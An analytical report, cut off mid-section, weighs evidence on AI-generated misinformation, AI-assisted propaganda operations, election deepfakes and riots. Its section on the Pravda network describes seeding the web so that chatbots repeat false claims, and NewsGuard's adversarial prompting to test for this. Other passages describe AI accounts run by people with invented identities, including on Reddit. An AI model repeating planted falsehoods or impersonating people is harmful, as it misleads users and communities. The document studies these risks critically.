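Full Fact's summary opens by stating that more people in the UK are exposed to more AI-generated misinformation than ever before. That is very likely true, since there was hardly any before 2022. It doesn't follow that people see more misinformation altogether. Suppose that false posts on a platform receive 10 million views a month, 5% of them for synthetic posts, and that two years later the synthetic share has tripled to 15%:

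| | Synthetic (million views) | Other (million views) | Total (million views) | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 5% |
| Later, if AI replaces older fakes | 1.5 | 8.5 | 10.0 | 15% |
| Later, if AI adds to them | 1.7 | 9.5 | 11.2 | 15% |

In the second row, a million views have moved from old fakes to new ones, so exposure hasn't changed, while in the third row it has grown by 12%. The share alone doesn't show whether exposure has grown.

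EDMO's members published 210 fact-checks on AI content in both October 2025 and June 2026, but the AI share rose from 12% to 15% because the total number of fact-checks fell from 1,722 to 1,361. The totals don't measure people's exposure to misinformation, because they depend on how many fact-checkers are working. A newsroom that can check only 40 claims a month will drop a fake made without AI for every AI-generated one it takes on. Its records will look as if AI is replacing older kinds of fakes even if both are becoming more common.

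The AI-generated share of misinformation sets a rough limit on how much AI can have added to the total. The increase reaches that limit only if none of the AI items took the place of older kinds of misinformation. In that case, EDMO's 235 AI cases in September 2026 would have added 18% to the other 1,290, and Full Fact's 24% share would mean an increase of 32%. AI would have to account for half of all misinformation to double the total. Fakes that nobody recognised would raise the limit. The calculation also counts items rather than views, though on X the difference in views was only about 10%.

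### Replacing old fakes or adding to them

Individual cases suggest both that AI-generated misinformation replaces older kinds and that it adds to them. One of the five false stories that EDMO found circulating most widely in Europe in September 2026 was that Ukrainians were being dragged off to the front, and both AI-generated and other misleading material supported it. Without the synthetic clips, people would probably have used real footage with false captions. AI videos of floods in Nepal and Tibet also look like replacements, since old disaster footage would have served the same purpose. It would have been harder to find a real photograph to miscaption in place of an image of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, wearing a Palestinian flag at the United Nations, though someone could have made that image with editing software.

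In the Community Notes data, notes on AI-generated media multiplied while notes on edited media did not fall. This could mean that AI-generated media added to edited media rather than replacing it, but if more people were writing notes, the steady count could hide a decline in edited media. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that demand for falsehoods was already satisfied, which would imply that AI-generated falsehoods replace existing ones. Their argument applies less well to entertaining fakes, whose viewers may not have been looking for misinformation.

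To settle the question, researchers would need a random sample of what people actually see, taken the same way each year and including posts that the platform later deletes. They could then track views per user of all false content, not just synthetic content, and check whether any increase falls on the small minority who already saw most of it. They could also follow accounts that start using AI to see whether they stop posting miscaptioned photographs. If a free image generator is released in some countries before others, researchers could compare the two groups. If AI only replaces older fakes, total views of false content should change no more in the countries that get the generator first than in the others. Platforms hold the view data needed for all these comparisons.

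## What have propaganda campaigns gained from AI?

AI could help propagandists produce more content, improve its quality, and use tactics that were impractical before. Campaigns can clearly produce more, and those writing in a foreign language now write better. But few of the operations that AI companies have exposed reached many people, and the most successful of them relied largely on old methods.

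### Imitating real propaganda

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared real foreign propaganda with GPT-3's imitations. They took six short articles from covert campaigns that journalists and researchers had linked to Iran or Russia. For each one, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, and had it write three new articles. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with the main points, such as the claim that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians.

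| What people had read on the subject | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The real propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| The same, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| The best of three articles from those prompts | 52.7% |

Propaganda that GPT-3 wrote without human help had 83% of the effect of the real propaganda (19.1 points versus 23.0). When a fluent English speaker helped a little, it was about as effective as the original.

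The last row overstates how persuasive the model is. The researchers used the survey answers themselves to pick the best article on each subject, so some of the winners probably came first by luck. A propagandist would have to guess which article was best or pay for a survey. The effects are large for a single article, probably because the claims were obscure. Few Americans would have had a firm view on whether Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

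GPT-3 is long out of date, and Goldstein and colleagues expected its successors to do at least as well. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current models, but later research on single messages suggests the gain would be modest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists one large experiment in which AI-written messages moved opinion by 9 points and human-written ones by 8. The bigger change since 2021 is probably that models need less help. Newer models write fluent English and rarely misinterpret a prompt, so a propagandist who knows little English no longer needs someone to fix the prompts.

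### A Russian site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) follows a Russian influence operation as it adopted AI. The operation ran DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, and the Russian broadcaster RT, and replaced the outlet's name with their own. On 20 September, they began using GPT-3 to rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The date is known because they accidentally published parts of the model's output meant for them, including notes on the slant they had requested.

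After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period. Wack and colleagues chose that baseline because output had slumped in the two months before the switch. They cannot rule out that something else changed at the same time. There is good reason to suspect this, because copying an article takes even less work than having a model rewrite it, so AI can't have saved the operators much writing. It may have saved them time choosing stories, since they also had a model score articles for importance, or they may have decided to expand.

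The evidence that AI broadened the site's coverage is weaker than it first appears. Wack and colleagues measured topic diversity by entropy, which is zero for an article about a single topic and rises as the article spreads over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, a factor of about 1.55, which they describe as "almost twice". This means that individual articles mixed more topics on average, but the site as a whole may not have covered more. A separate analysis found more about guns, crime and international news and less about American domestic news, which is a shift in coverage rather than a broadening.

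AI widened the range of articles that propaganda operators could use. An operator who copies articles has to find ones that already have the right slant, but an operator can use a model to add cynicism about NATO to an ordinary news report.

The rewritten articles were no more persuasive than the copied ones. In a survey experiment with 880 Americans, articles about the war in Ukraine from both periods increased agreement with their main point. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance, and people found the site equally credible either way.

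Most of these articles were also filler for a site whose main purpose was to make more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption, look credible. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated one that claimed President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues describe these stories as carefully crafted, and publishing 2.4 times as much filler around them doesn't mean that 2.4 times as many people believed them. AI may have helped the operation more by making its sites easy to replace. After the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, the operators quickly set up several similar sites.

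### How many operations found an audience?

OpenAI regularly reports on influence operations that it has caught using its models. It rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity that stays on one platform and attracts nobody outside the operation, to 6, for an operation that provokes a change of policy or a similarly concrete response. An operation reaches category 4 when it breaks into the news media and 5 when prominent people amplify it. These are some of its ratings:

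| Operation | What it did | Category |
|---|---|---|
| "Dark Clark" (Russia) | Ran a front organisation and planted stories in Latin America | 5 |
| "Bogus Bylines" (Iran) | Placed articles by invented journalists | 4 |
| "Bogus Bylines" (Iran) | Posted batches of social media comments | 2 |
| International Burke Institute campaign (Russia) | Promoted a supposed expert institute | Low 3 |
| "Stop News" (Russia) | Published videos with an AI newsreader, among other things | 3 at first |
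| "Vague Focus" | Ran supposed news accounts | Low 2 |
| Data centre campaign (China) | Posed as Americans opposed to data centres | 2 |
| "Tech and Tariffs" (China) | Spread false claims about ChatGPT's security | 1 |

The campaigns with lower ratings had very small audiences. The main X account of Stop News had 172 followers. Its YouTube videos averaged 5,100 views, but OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had re-shared them or cited them in the media. OpenAI found little or no engagement with most of the Tech and Tariffs posts. Vague Focus had one account with 17,000 followers, but OpenAI suspected that the operators had taken it over from someone else.

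OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers the two most successful operations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives their ratings and notes that Dark Clark was the first category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted. By then, OpenAI had exposed 30 operations in two and a half years. Those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

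Dark Clark got its rating for a hoax that hardly needed AI. The operators say they sent schools in Lima a fake email from the regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian outlet then said one school had held such an event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering Poland. The hoax drew a political reaction, but nobody has shown that it changed public opinion.

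The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, in which they took credit for events they had nothing to do with. They also used it to make some fakes, including forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). At least some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. But unwitting local employees did much of the research that the front organisation published.

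AI contributed more to the Iranian operation, which placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026 under the names of seven invented journalists. That is six or seven a month, so the operators did not need AI to produce that many. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI helped them write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for a similar Iranian operation a few years ago. The operators also mass-produced comments, which took far less effort but attracted few likes, views or replies.

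Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake journalists. But some of these placements were less impressive than they sound. One of the fake journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can publish without prior review. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that doesn't show how many people read the articles. Some of the articles may also have been true, even though their authors didn't exist.

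Other propagandists still don't use AI to write their articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 articles sampled from the International Burke Institute's website had been copied from elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for posts promoting the site.

### The operations nobody caught

These reports cover only operations that used OpenAI's models and that OpenAI detected. According to *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), French articles attributed to Storm-1516, a Russian operation, were most likely written with models from Meta's Llama 3 family, which are open, so people can run them unmonitored. The evidence for Llama 3 is indirect because it depends on how seven models rewrote the articles.

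Undetected operations could well be better than the known ones. Linvill points out that the Russian operators were caught partly because they wrote their reports with ChatGPT, the kind of mistake more careful operators would avoid. But successful campaigns could also be more likely to be caught, because a large audience gives journalists and platforms more reason to investigate.

OpenAI also has its own interests. CyberScoop notes that it is not neutral on data centres, which it wants to build. Even so, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no evidence that the Chinese campaign had meaningfully spread beyond its own activity.

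### Swarms, step by step

The campaigns described so far used AI to help with familiar work, but the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues fear would be a new tactic. Four things have to happen for a swarm's fake majority to sway a community, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

First, the accounts have to run themselves. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risk in Africa, concludes that components such as memory, consistent personas and adaptive planning are already emerging, but nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are widely deployed. Its definition of a swarm excludes simple botnets and human-led campaigns that use AI to write posts. The closest documented case may be a commercial operation, reported by Anthropic in April 2025, that used Claude to run more than 100 political personas and decide when they should like,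 share or comment on other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their content went viral.

Second, the accounts have to pass as people. They probably can, because people often mistake a model for a human in conversation, but platforms can look for suspicious patterns of behaviour that no individual reader would notice.

Third, real users have to pay attention to them. Most of the operations in OpenAI's reports failed to get that attention. A swarm might do better by joining existing discussions.

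The last step is for the apparent majority to change minds, and there is little evidence on whether it does. In the British experiments with 19 models, telling people that others agreed was slightly less persuasive than using no particular strategy. But those people heard about a majority from one chatbot, which is very different from seeing twenty apparent neighbours agree. Nobody seems to have measured how a swarm of AI accounts affects opinions in a real community.

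### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich came closest to testing AI personas in a real community, and their experiment caused a scandal. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some were generic, some imitated the style of comments that had won deltas, and some drew on the original poster's age, gender, politics and other traits, which the researchers used a second model to infer from the poster's history on Reddit.

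According to the researchers' draft, the personalised comments received deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the imitations 9%, compared with about 3% for human commenters. Personal data again seems to have added very little.

The comparison with humans is weak. The researchers did not randomly assign people to human or AI replies, and the human figure includes people who weren't trying hard to persuade anyone. Users of this forum have also asked to hear the other side, unlike most people who argue about politics online. A delta shows that someone acknowledged a good argument, but it doesn't show whether their opinion was any different a week later. The experiment is better evidence that AI accounts can go unnoticed. Reddit's automatic systems banned some of them, but the forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them.

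The moderators objected that nobody had consented and that the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The accounts had also lied about who they were. One claimed to be a rape survivor, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it, that society needed to know about the danger, and that they could not study it realistically if participants knew they were talking to AI. Their university's ethics committee had advised them to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. After the complaints, the university formally warned the lead researcher and Reddit threatened legal action. The team agreed not to publish, so outside researchers have never been able to check the results properly.

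### Planting stories for chatbots to find

Propagandists may also try to reach chatbot users by filling the web with pages that chatbots will later draw on. The main suspect is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that republish millions of articles a year but have few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in about a third of their answers.

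Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported a much lower figure in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Four chatbots repeated Russian disinformation in 5% of their answers and cited Pravda sites in 8%. The citations appeared mostly in answers about obscure claims that reliable outlets had barely covered. They therefore blamed gaps in the available information rather than successful manipulation.

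The two tests used different questions. NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the network had already spread, and wrote some of its prompts as if they came from a person who believed the claim or wanted help spreading it. That is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it can't show how often ordinary users receive false answers. Even a one-in-three failure rate would mislead few people if hardly anyone asked those questions.

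The remedy depends on why chatbots repeat the false claims. If the cause is gaps in reliable coverage, chatbots would likely stop repeating a claim once reputable outlets have covered it, and the risk would be greatest in the first hours of a news event. If the network's articles have instead influenced the models during training, the false answers would likely persist even when a chatbot isn't searching the web. Researchers could test which explanation is right by asking chatbots the same questions with search on and off, before and after reliable reports appear.

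## Has synthetic content changed elections or set off unrest?

Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in a national election in 2023 or 2024, just as convincing fakes became almost free to make. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, said deepfakes of politicians could change how people vote and compared them to an atomic bomb, as Tech Policy Press recounts. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) report in *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* that six weeks before the American presidential election, more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread misleading information.

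### The audits of 2024

Simon and Altay concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that AI had mattered much less in these elections than politicians' own willingness to lie and break norms. One reason they give is that campaigns of any kind rarely change votes. They cite a 2017 analysis by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, in which 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Nine new experiments by the same researchers also averaged zero. A later experiment showed advertisements to 2 million persuadable voters for eight months and found only very small effects on turnout. These results are good reasons to expect little from AI, but they don't measure its effect because the campaigns in those experiments did not use it.

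Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed all 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections that the magazine *WIRED* had collected from around the world. Their study for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found no intention to deceive in 39 of them. These included parodies, translated speeches, unintentional chatbot errors and a Californian candidate's open use of a clone of his own voice when he had laryngitis. Another four were financial scams that used a politician's face, and the remaining 35 were attempts at political deception.

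For each deceptive item, they then estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a voice actor or video editor. The estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. The News Literacy Project, which tracked falsehoods about the American election, found seven times as many cruder fakes made without AI as fakes made with it. In Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to 1.

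The cost estimate shows that somebody could have made the same fakes without AI, but not that they would have. A few hundred dollars would not deter a political party, but it might deter a prankster. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact, the street magician who made the recording needed 20 minutes and $1. The political consultant who paid for the recording could easily have afforded an impersonator. Up to 20,000 people got the call, and Biden won the primary comfortably.

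The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, counted only fakes that had gone viral and found 16 in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. According to VICE, it concluded that there was almost no evidence that they affected the results. In an earlier review, the Institute had checked whether candidates did noticeably better or worse than the polls predicted. That check would catch only a very large effect, because polls can be wrong for reasons unrelated to deepfakes. This happened in Britain that July, when the final polls overstated Labour's lead by about seven points.

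Brennen and colleagues argue that these audits don't prove AI had no effect. They spent months building an archive of AI in American political communication and found 71 examples. Meta and Google label some political advertisements as digitally created, but the data that researchers can download doesn't include the label, so the team had to open each advertisement and look for a small grey line. Political consultants sent in very few examples, perhaps because voters dislike the practice. Kapoor and Narayanan also say their low total could mean that deepfakes were rare or that the database missed many.

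The audits are better evidence that no single fake swung a national election than that small fakes did no harm. A fake that swung a national election would have had to reach a great many people, and journalists were looking hard for one. Hundreds of small fakes in private groups or council races could have escaped every list. Some researchers also think deepfakes had effects other than changing votes. Schiff, one of the experts PolitiFact consulted, thought they had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between the parties and making misleading impressions of candidates stick.

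### Slovakia

The case most often cited as an exception is the Slovak parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. Two days earlier, a recording began to circulate in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both denied having the conversation, and fact-checkers found signs that AI had produced the recording. Slovakia bans campaigning in the last two days before an election, which made the recording harder to rebut. Smer, led by Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, then beat Progressive Slovakia by 22.9% to 18.0%.

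That gap was about 148,000 votes out of nearly 3 million. To decide which party came first, the recording would have had to persuade about 74,000 people, or one voter in forty, to switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or keep twice as many Progressive Slovakia supporters at home. Either is possible, but nobody has shown that either happened. Coming first also did not guarantee that Smer would govern, because Fico needed two other parties for a majority.

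The right comparison for the election result is with polls from before the recording appeared, which had the two parties close together. A late shift of a few points could be due to the recording, to people who made up their minds late, or to ordinary polling error. People who blame the recording sometimes point out that exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead. This is a mistake, because exit polls question people who have just voted, so any votes the recording changed would already be reflected in their answers. The gap between the exit polls and the result is an error in the exit polls.

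Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in 2024 that the story of an election stolen by deepfake was overblown, and that it drew attention away from low trust in institutions and politicians who spread pro-Russian messages themselves. Their explanation isn't proven either, but it describes conditions that had existed for years. Someone probably used AI to deceive Slovak voters just before the election, but the evidence doesn't show how many changed their vote because of it.

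### Romania

AI's part is much less clear in Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024, two days before the run-off. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had barely registered in the polls until shortly before the election, had come first with 22.9%. He had declared no campaign spending. Intelligence documents declassified by the president described payments to influencers and a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote.

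In its ruling, the court cited the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence in the campaign, alongside undeclared funding. But it did not identify a deepfake that had misled voters, or estimate how many votes any of this had changed. Coordinated accounts, paid influencers and a recommendation algorithm that promotes whatever is popular all existed before generative AI. Romanian journalists later reported that the National Liberals, a mainstream party, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that helped Georgescu, which complicates the story of a foreign operation.

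Romania is therefore a serious case of alleged manipulation through social media, and a court cancelled an election over it, but it is weak evidence about synthetic content. It is more useful as a reminder of how few votes can change an outcome. Elena Lasconi reached the annulled run-off by beating the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, by 2,740 votes out of more than 9 million, a margin of 0.03 percentage points.

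### The 2026 midterms

In the American midterm elections of November 2026, the main users of synthetic video were the campaigns themselves, which paid to show it to voters. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 advertisements made partly or wholly with AI, with about $20 million spent on showing them. By early September it had found 164, with spending of just under $80 million (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By 11 October there were 220, with spending of more than $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 in 2024 (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). The final spending figure was $187 million (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

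These sums measure spending on airtime, not on AI. The average advertisement in the October count had over $600,000 behind it, so its makers paid for its exposure. Without AI, the money would presumably have bought ordinary attack advertisements. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reports more than $10 billion for all campaign advertising, so the $187 million is less than 2% of the total.

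The count is certainly too low. The Wesleyan Media Project finds these advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and its own staff, who look for visible signs of AI, so it is most likely to miss the fakes that are hardest to spot.

Republican advertisers ran 81% of the advertisements in the October count and Democrats ran 12%, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that using AI was less risky for Republican candidates because their voters viewed it more favourably.

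### Open use, satire and deception

Not all of the 220 were deceptive. Some advertisers used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. Others made no attempt to pass their fakes off as real. During the Texas primary in February, Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, published a fake video of his Republican rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat, Jasmine Crockett. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the video ended with a disclaimer and showed people moving unnaturally in front of a faceless crowd. Political consultants and influencers tend to make their use of AI obvious to limit reputational and legal risks, according to *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a different study from the similarly titled one about DC Weekly.

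Only 27% of the 220 advertisements had a disclaimer, but a missing disclaimer does not always mean deception. An AI-generated handshake, for example, deceives nobody about anything important even without a label. Labelled videos can also mislead. In March the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a realistic fake video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, reading out social media posts he had written years earlier. The video also had him approve of the posts with an invented remark, "So true. So true." The words "AI-generated" appeared in small type in a corner, according to Reuters (2026).

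Paxton, who went on to win the nomination, later ran an advertisement in which Talarico rewrites the Book of Genesis with a nonbinary God and then draws in a Bible with crayons. Reporters disagreed about the monologue. Rogelberg calls it fabricated, while Dale Leal says it puts things Talarico really said in an absurd setting. A notice about AI appeared after 20 seconds. The scene works as satire because hardly anyone would think Talarico had defaced a Bible on camera, but it could easily give viewers a false idea of what he believes. Tuquero (2026), in *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims*, found that AI advertisements from a conservative non-profit group also skewed his words and positions.

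Advertisements that show real people saying or doing things they never did come closest to plain deception. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026), an article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes one that showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". In a school board race near Columbus, Ohio, in autumn 2025, three men published AI clips of their three female opponents saying outrageous things. People argued over whether the clips were dangerous or just a joke, according to The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*.

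Nobody seems to have sorted all 220 advertisements into these groups. A useful count would record whether each advertisement shows a real person, whether that person said or did what it shows, and whether an ordinary viewer would think the scene was real. Without that count, the $187 million measures how fast campaigns adopted AI and gives only an upper limit on their spending on known deceptions.

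### Did the advertisements work?

Talarico won, and in late November NPR reviewed the campaign and found that AI-made advertisements had not swayed voters. No one appears to have tested these advertisements in a randomised experiment during the campaign, so a judgement like NPR's has to rest on weaker evidence, namely who won, how the polls moved, and what voters and political professionals thought.

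His victory shows only that any damage from the advertisements was smaller than the lead he would have had without them. They could have cut a three-point lead to two, and he would still have won. The result may also reflect his opponent, whom some Republicans considered a mistake, and the great deal of other advertising both candidates ran. The three men in Ohio lost, but candidates may turn to a risky tactic because they are already behind, in which case a loss is weak evidence about the tactic's effect.

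There are good reasons to think the advertisements did little or even backfired. In a survey that Greenwood cites, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Talarico appealed to this disapproval in his own advertisements. In one, he walks among television sets playing the attacks and denies them in turn, and another carries the line "Made by humans, not AI", according to Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University suggests in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that Paxton might have done better just to use Talarico's real quotations.

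An advertisement can also succeed without gaining votes. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that such videos are aimed mainly at online supporters, who share them, follow the candidate and give money. Cailin O'Connor of the University of California, Irvine, argues in the Axios article that a fake's emotional effect can persist even in people who know it is fake. Ridout adds that candidates may spend their time rebutting false claims instead of presenting their own plans. Talarico's winning campaign included denials on a subject his opponents had chosen.

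To find out what AI added, researchers would have to compare the synthetic Talarico with an ordinary advertisement in which a narrator reads the same posts.

### Why half a point is so hard to find

Suppose that researchers did run an experiment on real votes. One group, or arm, sees an advertisement and the other doesn't. Half of the second group votes for the candidate, and the advertisement truly lowers that share by half a percentage point. The number of people needed in each arm is roughly

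*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the share voting for the candidate (0.5) and *d* is the effect (0.005). The 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance, which limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. The result is

7.85 × 0.5 ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 157,000 people in each arm.

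Because the effect is squared, the numbers climb very fast as it shrinks:

| True effect | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 0.5 points | 157,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million |

The last row applies if the advertisement moves its viewers by half a point but only a fifth of the people assigned to it see it. Researchers need only a fifth as many people if they ask everyone beforehand how they mean to vote and the answers account for 80% of the variation in actual votes. Detecting a half-point difference between arms would still take about 31,000 people in each arm, and the researchers would have to find out how each of them voted.

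Most of the persuasion experiments described so far had a few thousand participants, enough to detect the large shifts in opinion that follow a conversation with a chatbot but far too few to detect a half-point effect on votes. Comparing election results with polls is even less precise. So when a study of an election reports no effect, it has usually ruled out a large effect but provides little evidence about a small one.

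A small shift in votes can change the result of a close election. Donald Trump would have lost Wisconsin in 2016 if half a percent of the state's voters had switched from him to Hillary Clinton. In Romania, a far smaller shift would have changed who reached the run-off.

The same arithmetic also means that no one can show that AI did swing a close election, and a possible half-point effect is not evidence of a real one. An ordinary advertisement, a candidate's bad debate or rain on polling day could each shift the vote by half a point too. The field experiments that Simon and Altay cite make large effects from AI advertisements unlikely but leave room for small ones, which would add to the other small influences on a vote and would matter only where the race was already close.

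### The claim behind the riots

A riot is easier to observe than a half-point shift in the vote, but it can still be hard to isolate the part synthetic content played in it. On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, people on social media were giving the attacker an invented name, "Ali Al-Shakati", and he was supposedly an asylum seeker who had come to Britain by boat. The real attacker was born in Cardiff to Rwandan parents, but the public did not learn his name until 1 August because the law restricts the naming of suspects under 18. On the evening of 30 July, a crowd attacked a mosque in Southport. Riots followed in more than a dozen towns and cities over the next week, and police made more than a thousand arrests.

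The false claim that mattered was a made-up name and history, which took one person and a few words of text. There is no evidence that AI invented either. Synthetic images and AI-made songs came afterwards. An X account called Europe Invasion posted an image of bearded men in traditional Muslim dress outside Parliament, one waving a knife, behind a crying child in a Union Jack T-shirt. It had about 900,000 views within days. The image contained no factual claim that anyone could check, but it expressed an anger that the false name had already directed at Muslims and migrants.

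The false name can't fully explain the riots, since the worst weekend of violence came after the authorities had published the real one. Some rioters may not have heard the correction or believed it, and others were probably angry about immigration whoever the attacker was. The AI images may have helped to keep people angry or bring them onto the streets, but nobody has shown that riots were more likely in towns where people saw more of them. Without such a comparison, the evidence shows only that AI added images to a rumour that was already dangerous.

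Something similar happened weeks later in Springfield, Ohio. A rumour that Haitian immigrants were eating people's pets spread from a local Facebook post to Trump's debate with Kamala Harris, and dozens of hoax bomb threats closed schools and public buildings. AI images of Trump protecting cats and ducks circulated widely, but Trump did far more to spread the rumour by repeating it on television. The security researcher Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive its spread.

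### Wartime fakes

Reliable information is scarce in a war, and people want to see what is happening. Synthetic footage of missile strikes and ruined buildings circulated during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, and again during the war in Iran in 2026. The three most viewed fakes that BBC Verify found in the 2025 war had over 100 million views between them, so a lack of exposure clearly wasn't what limited their influence.

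Their effect is much less clear. A fake video of a burning city can matter if a government, an army or a frightened crowd acts on the false belief that a particular strike did great damage. No such case seems to have been documented in either war. Both sides were really firing missiles, so people already had reason to be afraid or angry, and governments have better sources than X. Many viewers may also have shared videos that flattered their own side without much caring whether the videos were real.

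The danger is probably greatest in the first minutes after a supposed attack, before anyone can check. In May 2023 an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, partly through an account posing as a Bloomberg news feed. The American stock market dipped by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, once officials had denied the story. The synthetic image probably made the story more convincing than a caption alone would have. A generated picture can also take longer to check than a real photograph of some other explosion, because there is no original to find.

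## Can fakes do harm without being believed?

Fakes can do harm without being believed, because their existence can help a politician caught on tape to deny a genuine recording. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend in 2019. Other harms do depend on belief. A fake picture of a burning building, for example, causes panic only if people think it is real.

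A denial can be useful even if nobody in authority accepts it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a commander filmed giving an unlawful order, who might tell the International Criminal Court that someone had cloned his voice. Even if the judges rejected this claim, he would still have delayed the trial, forced an expensive dispute between experts and given his supporters something to repeat.

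How much credence such a denial deserves depends on how common fakes are, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) analyzes the liar's dividend in these terms. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 political recordings are genuine, and that a detector labels 70% of the genuine ones and 30% of the fakes as genuine. That makes 630 genuine recordings and 30 fakes, so a recording labeled genuine has a 4.5% chance of being fake. If half of all recordings were fake, the chance would be 30%. Voters don't know the true share of fakes, so they have to rely on what they have heard. A liar can therefore benefit from exaggerated talk about deepfakes even where deepfakes are rare.

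*Can deepfakes manipulate us?* points out that much of the writing about these dangers is speculation. This writing also tends to merge three outcomes: people reject true content, they trust the news less, and politicians escape blame. Any of these can happen without the others. In January 2021, some of Donald Trump's supporters decided that a real video of him conceding the election was a deepfake. They rejected true content, but no politician escaped blame. A voter might also believe that a damaging tape is real and still admire the politician for attacking the journalists who published it.

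### Rejecting what is true

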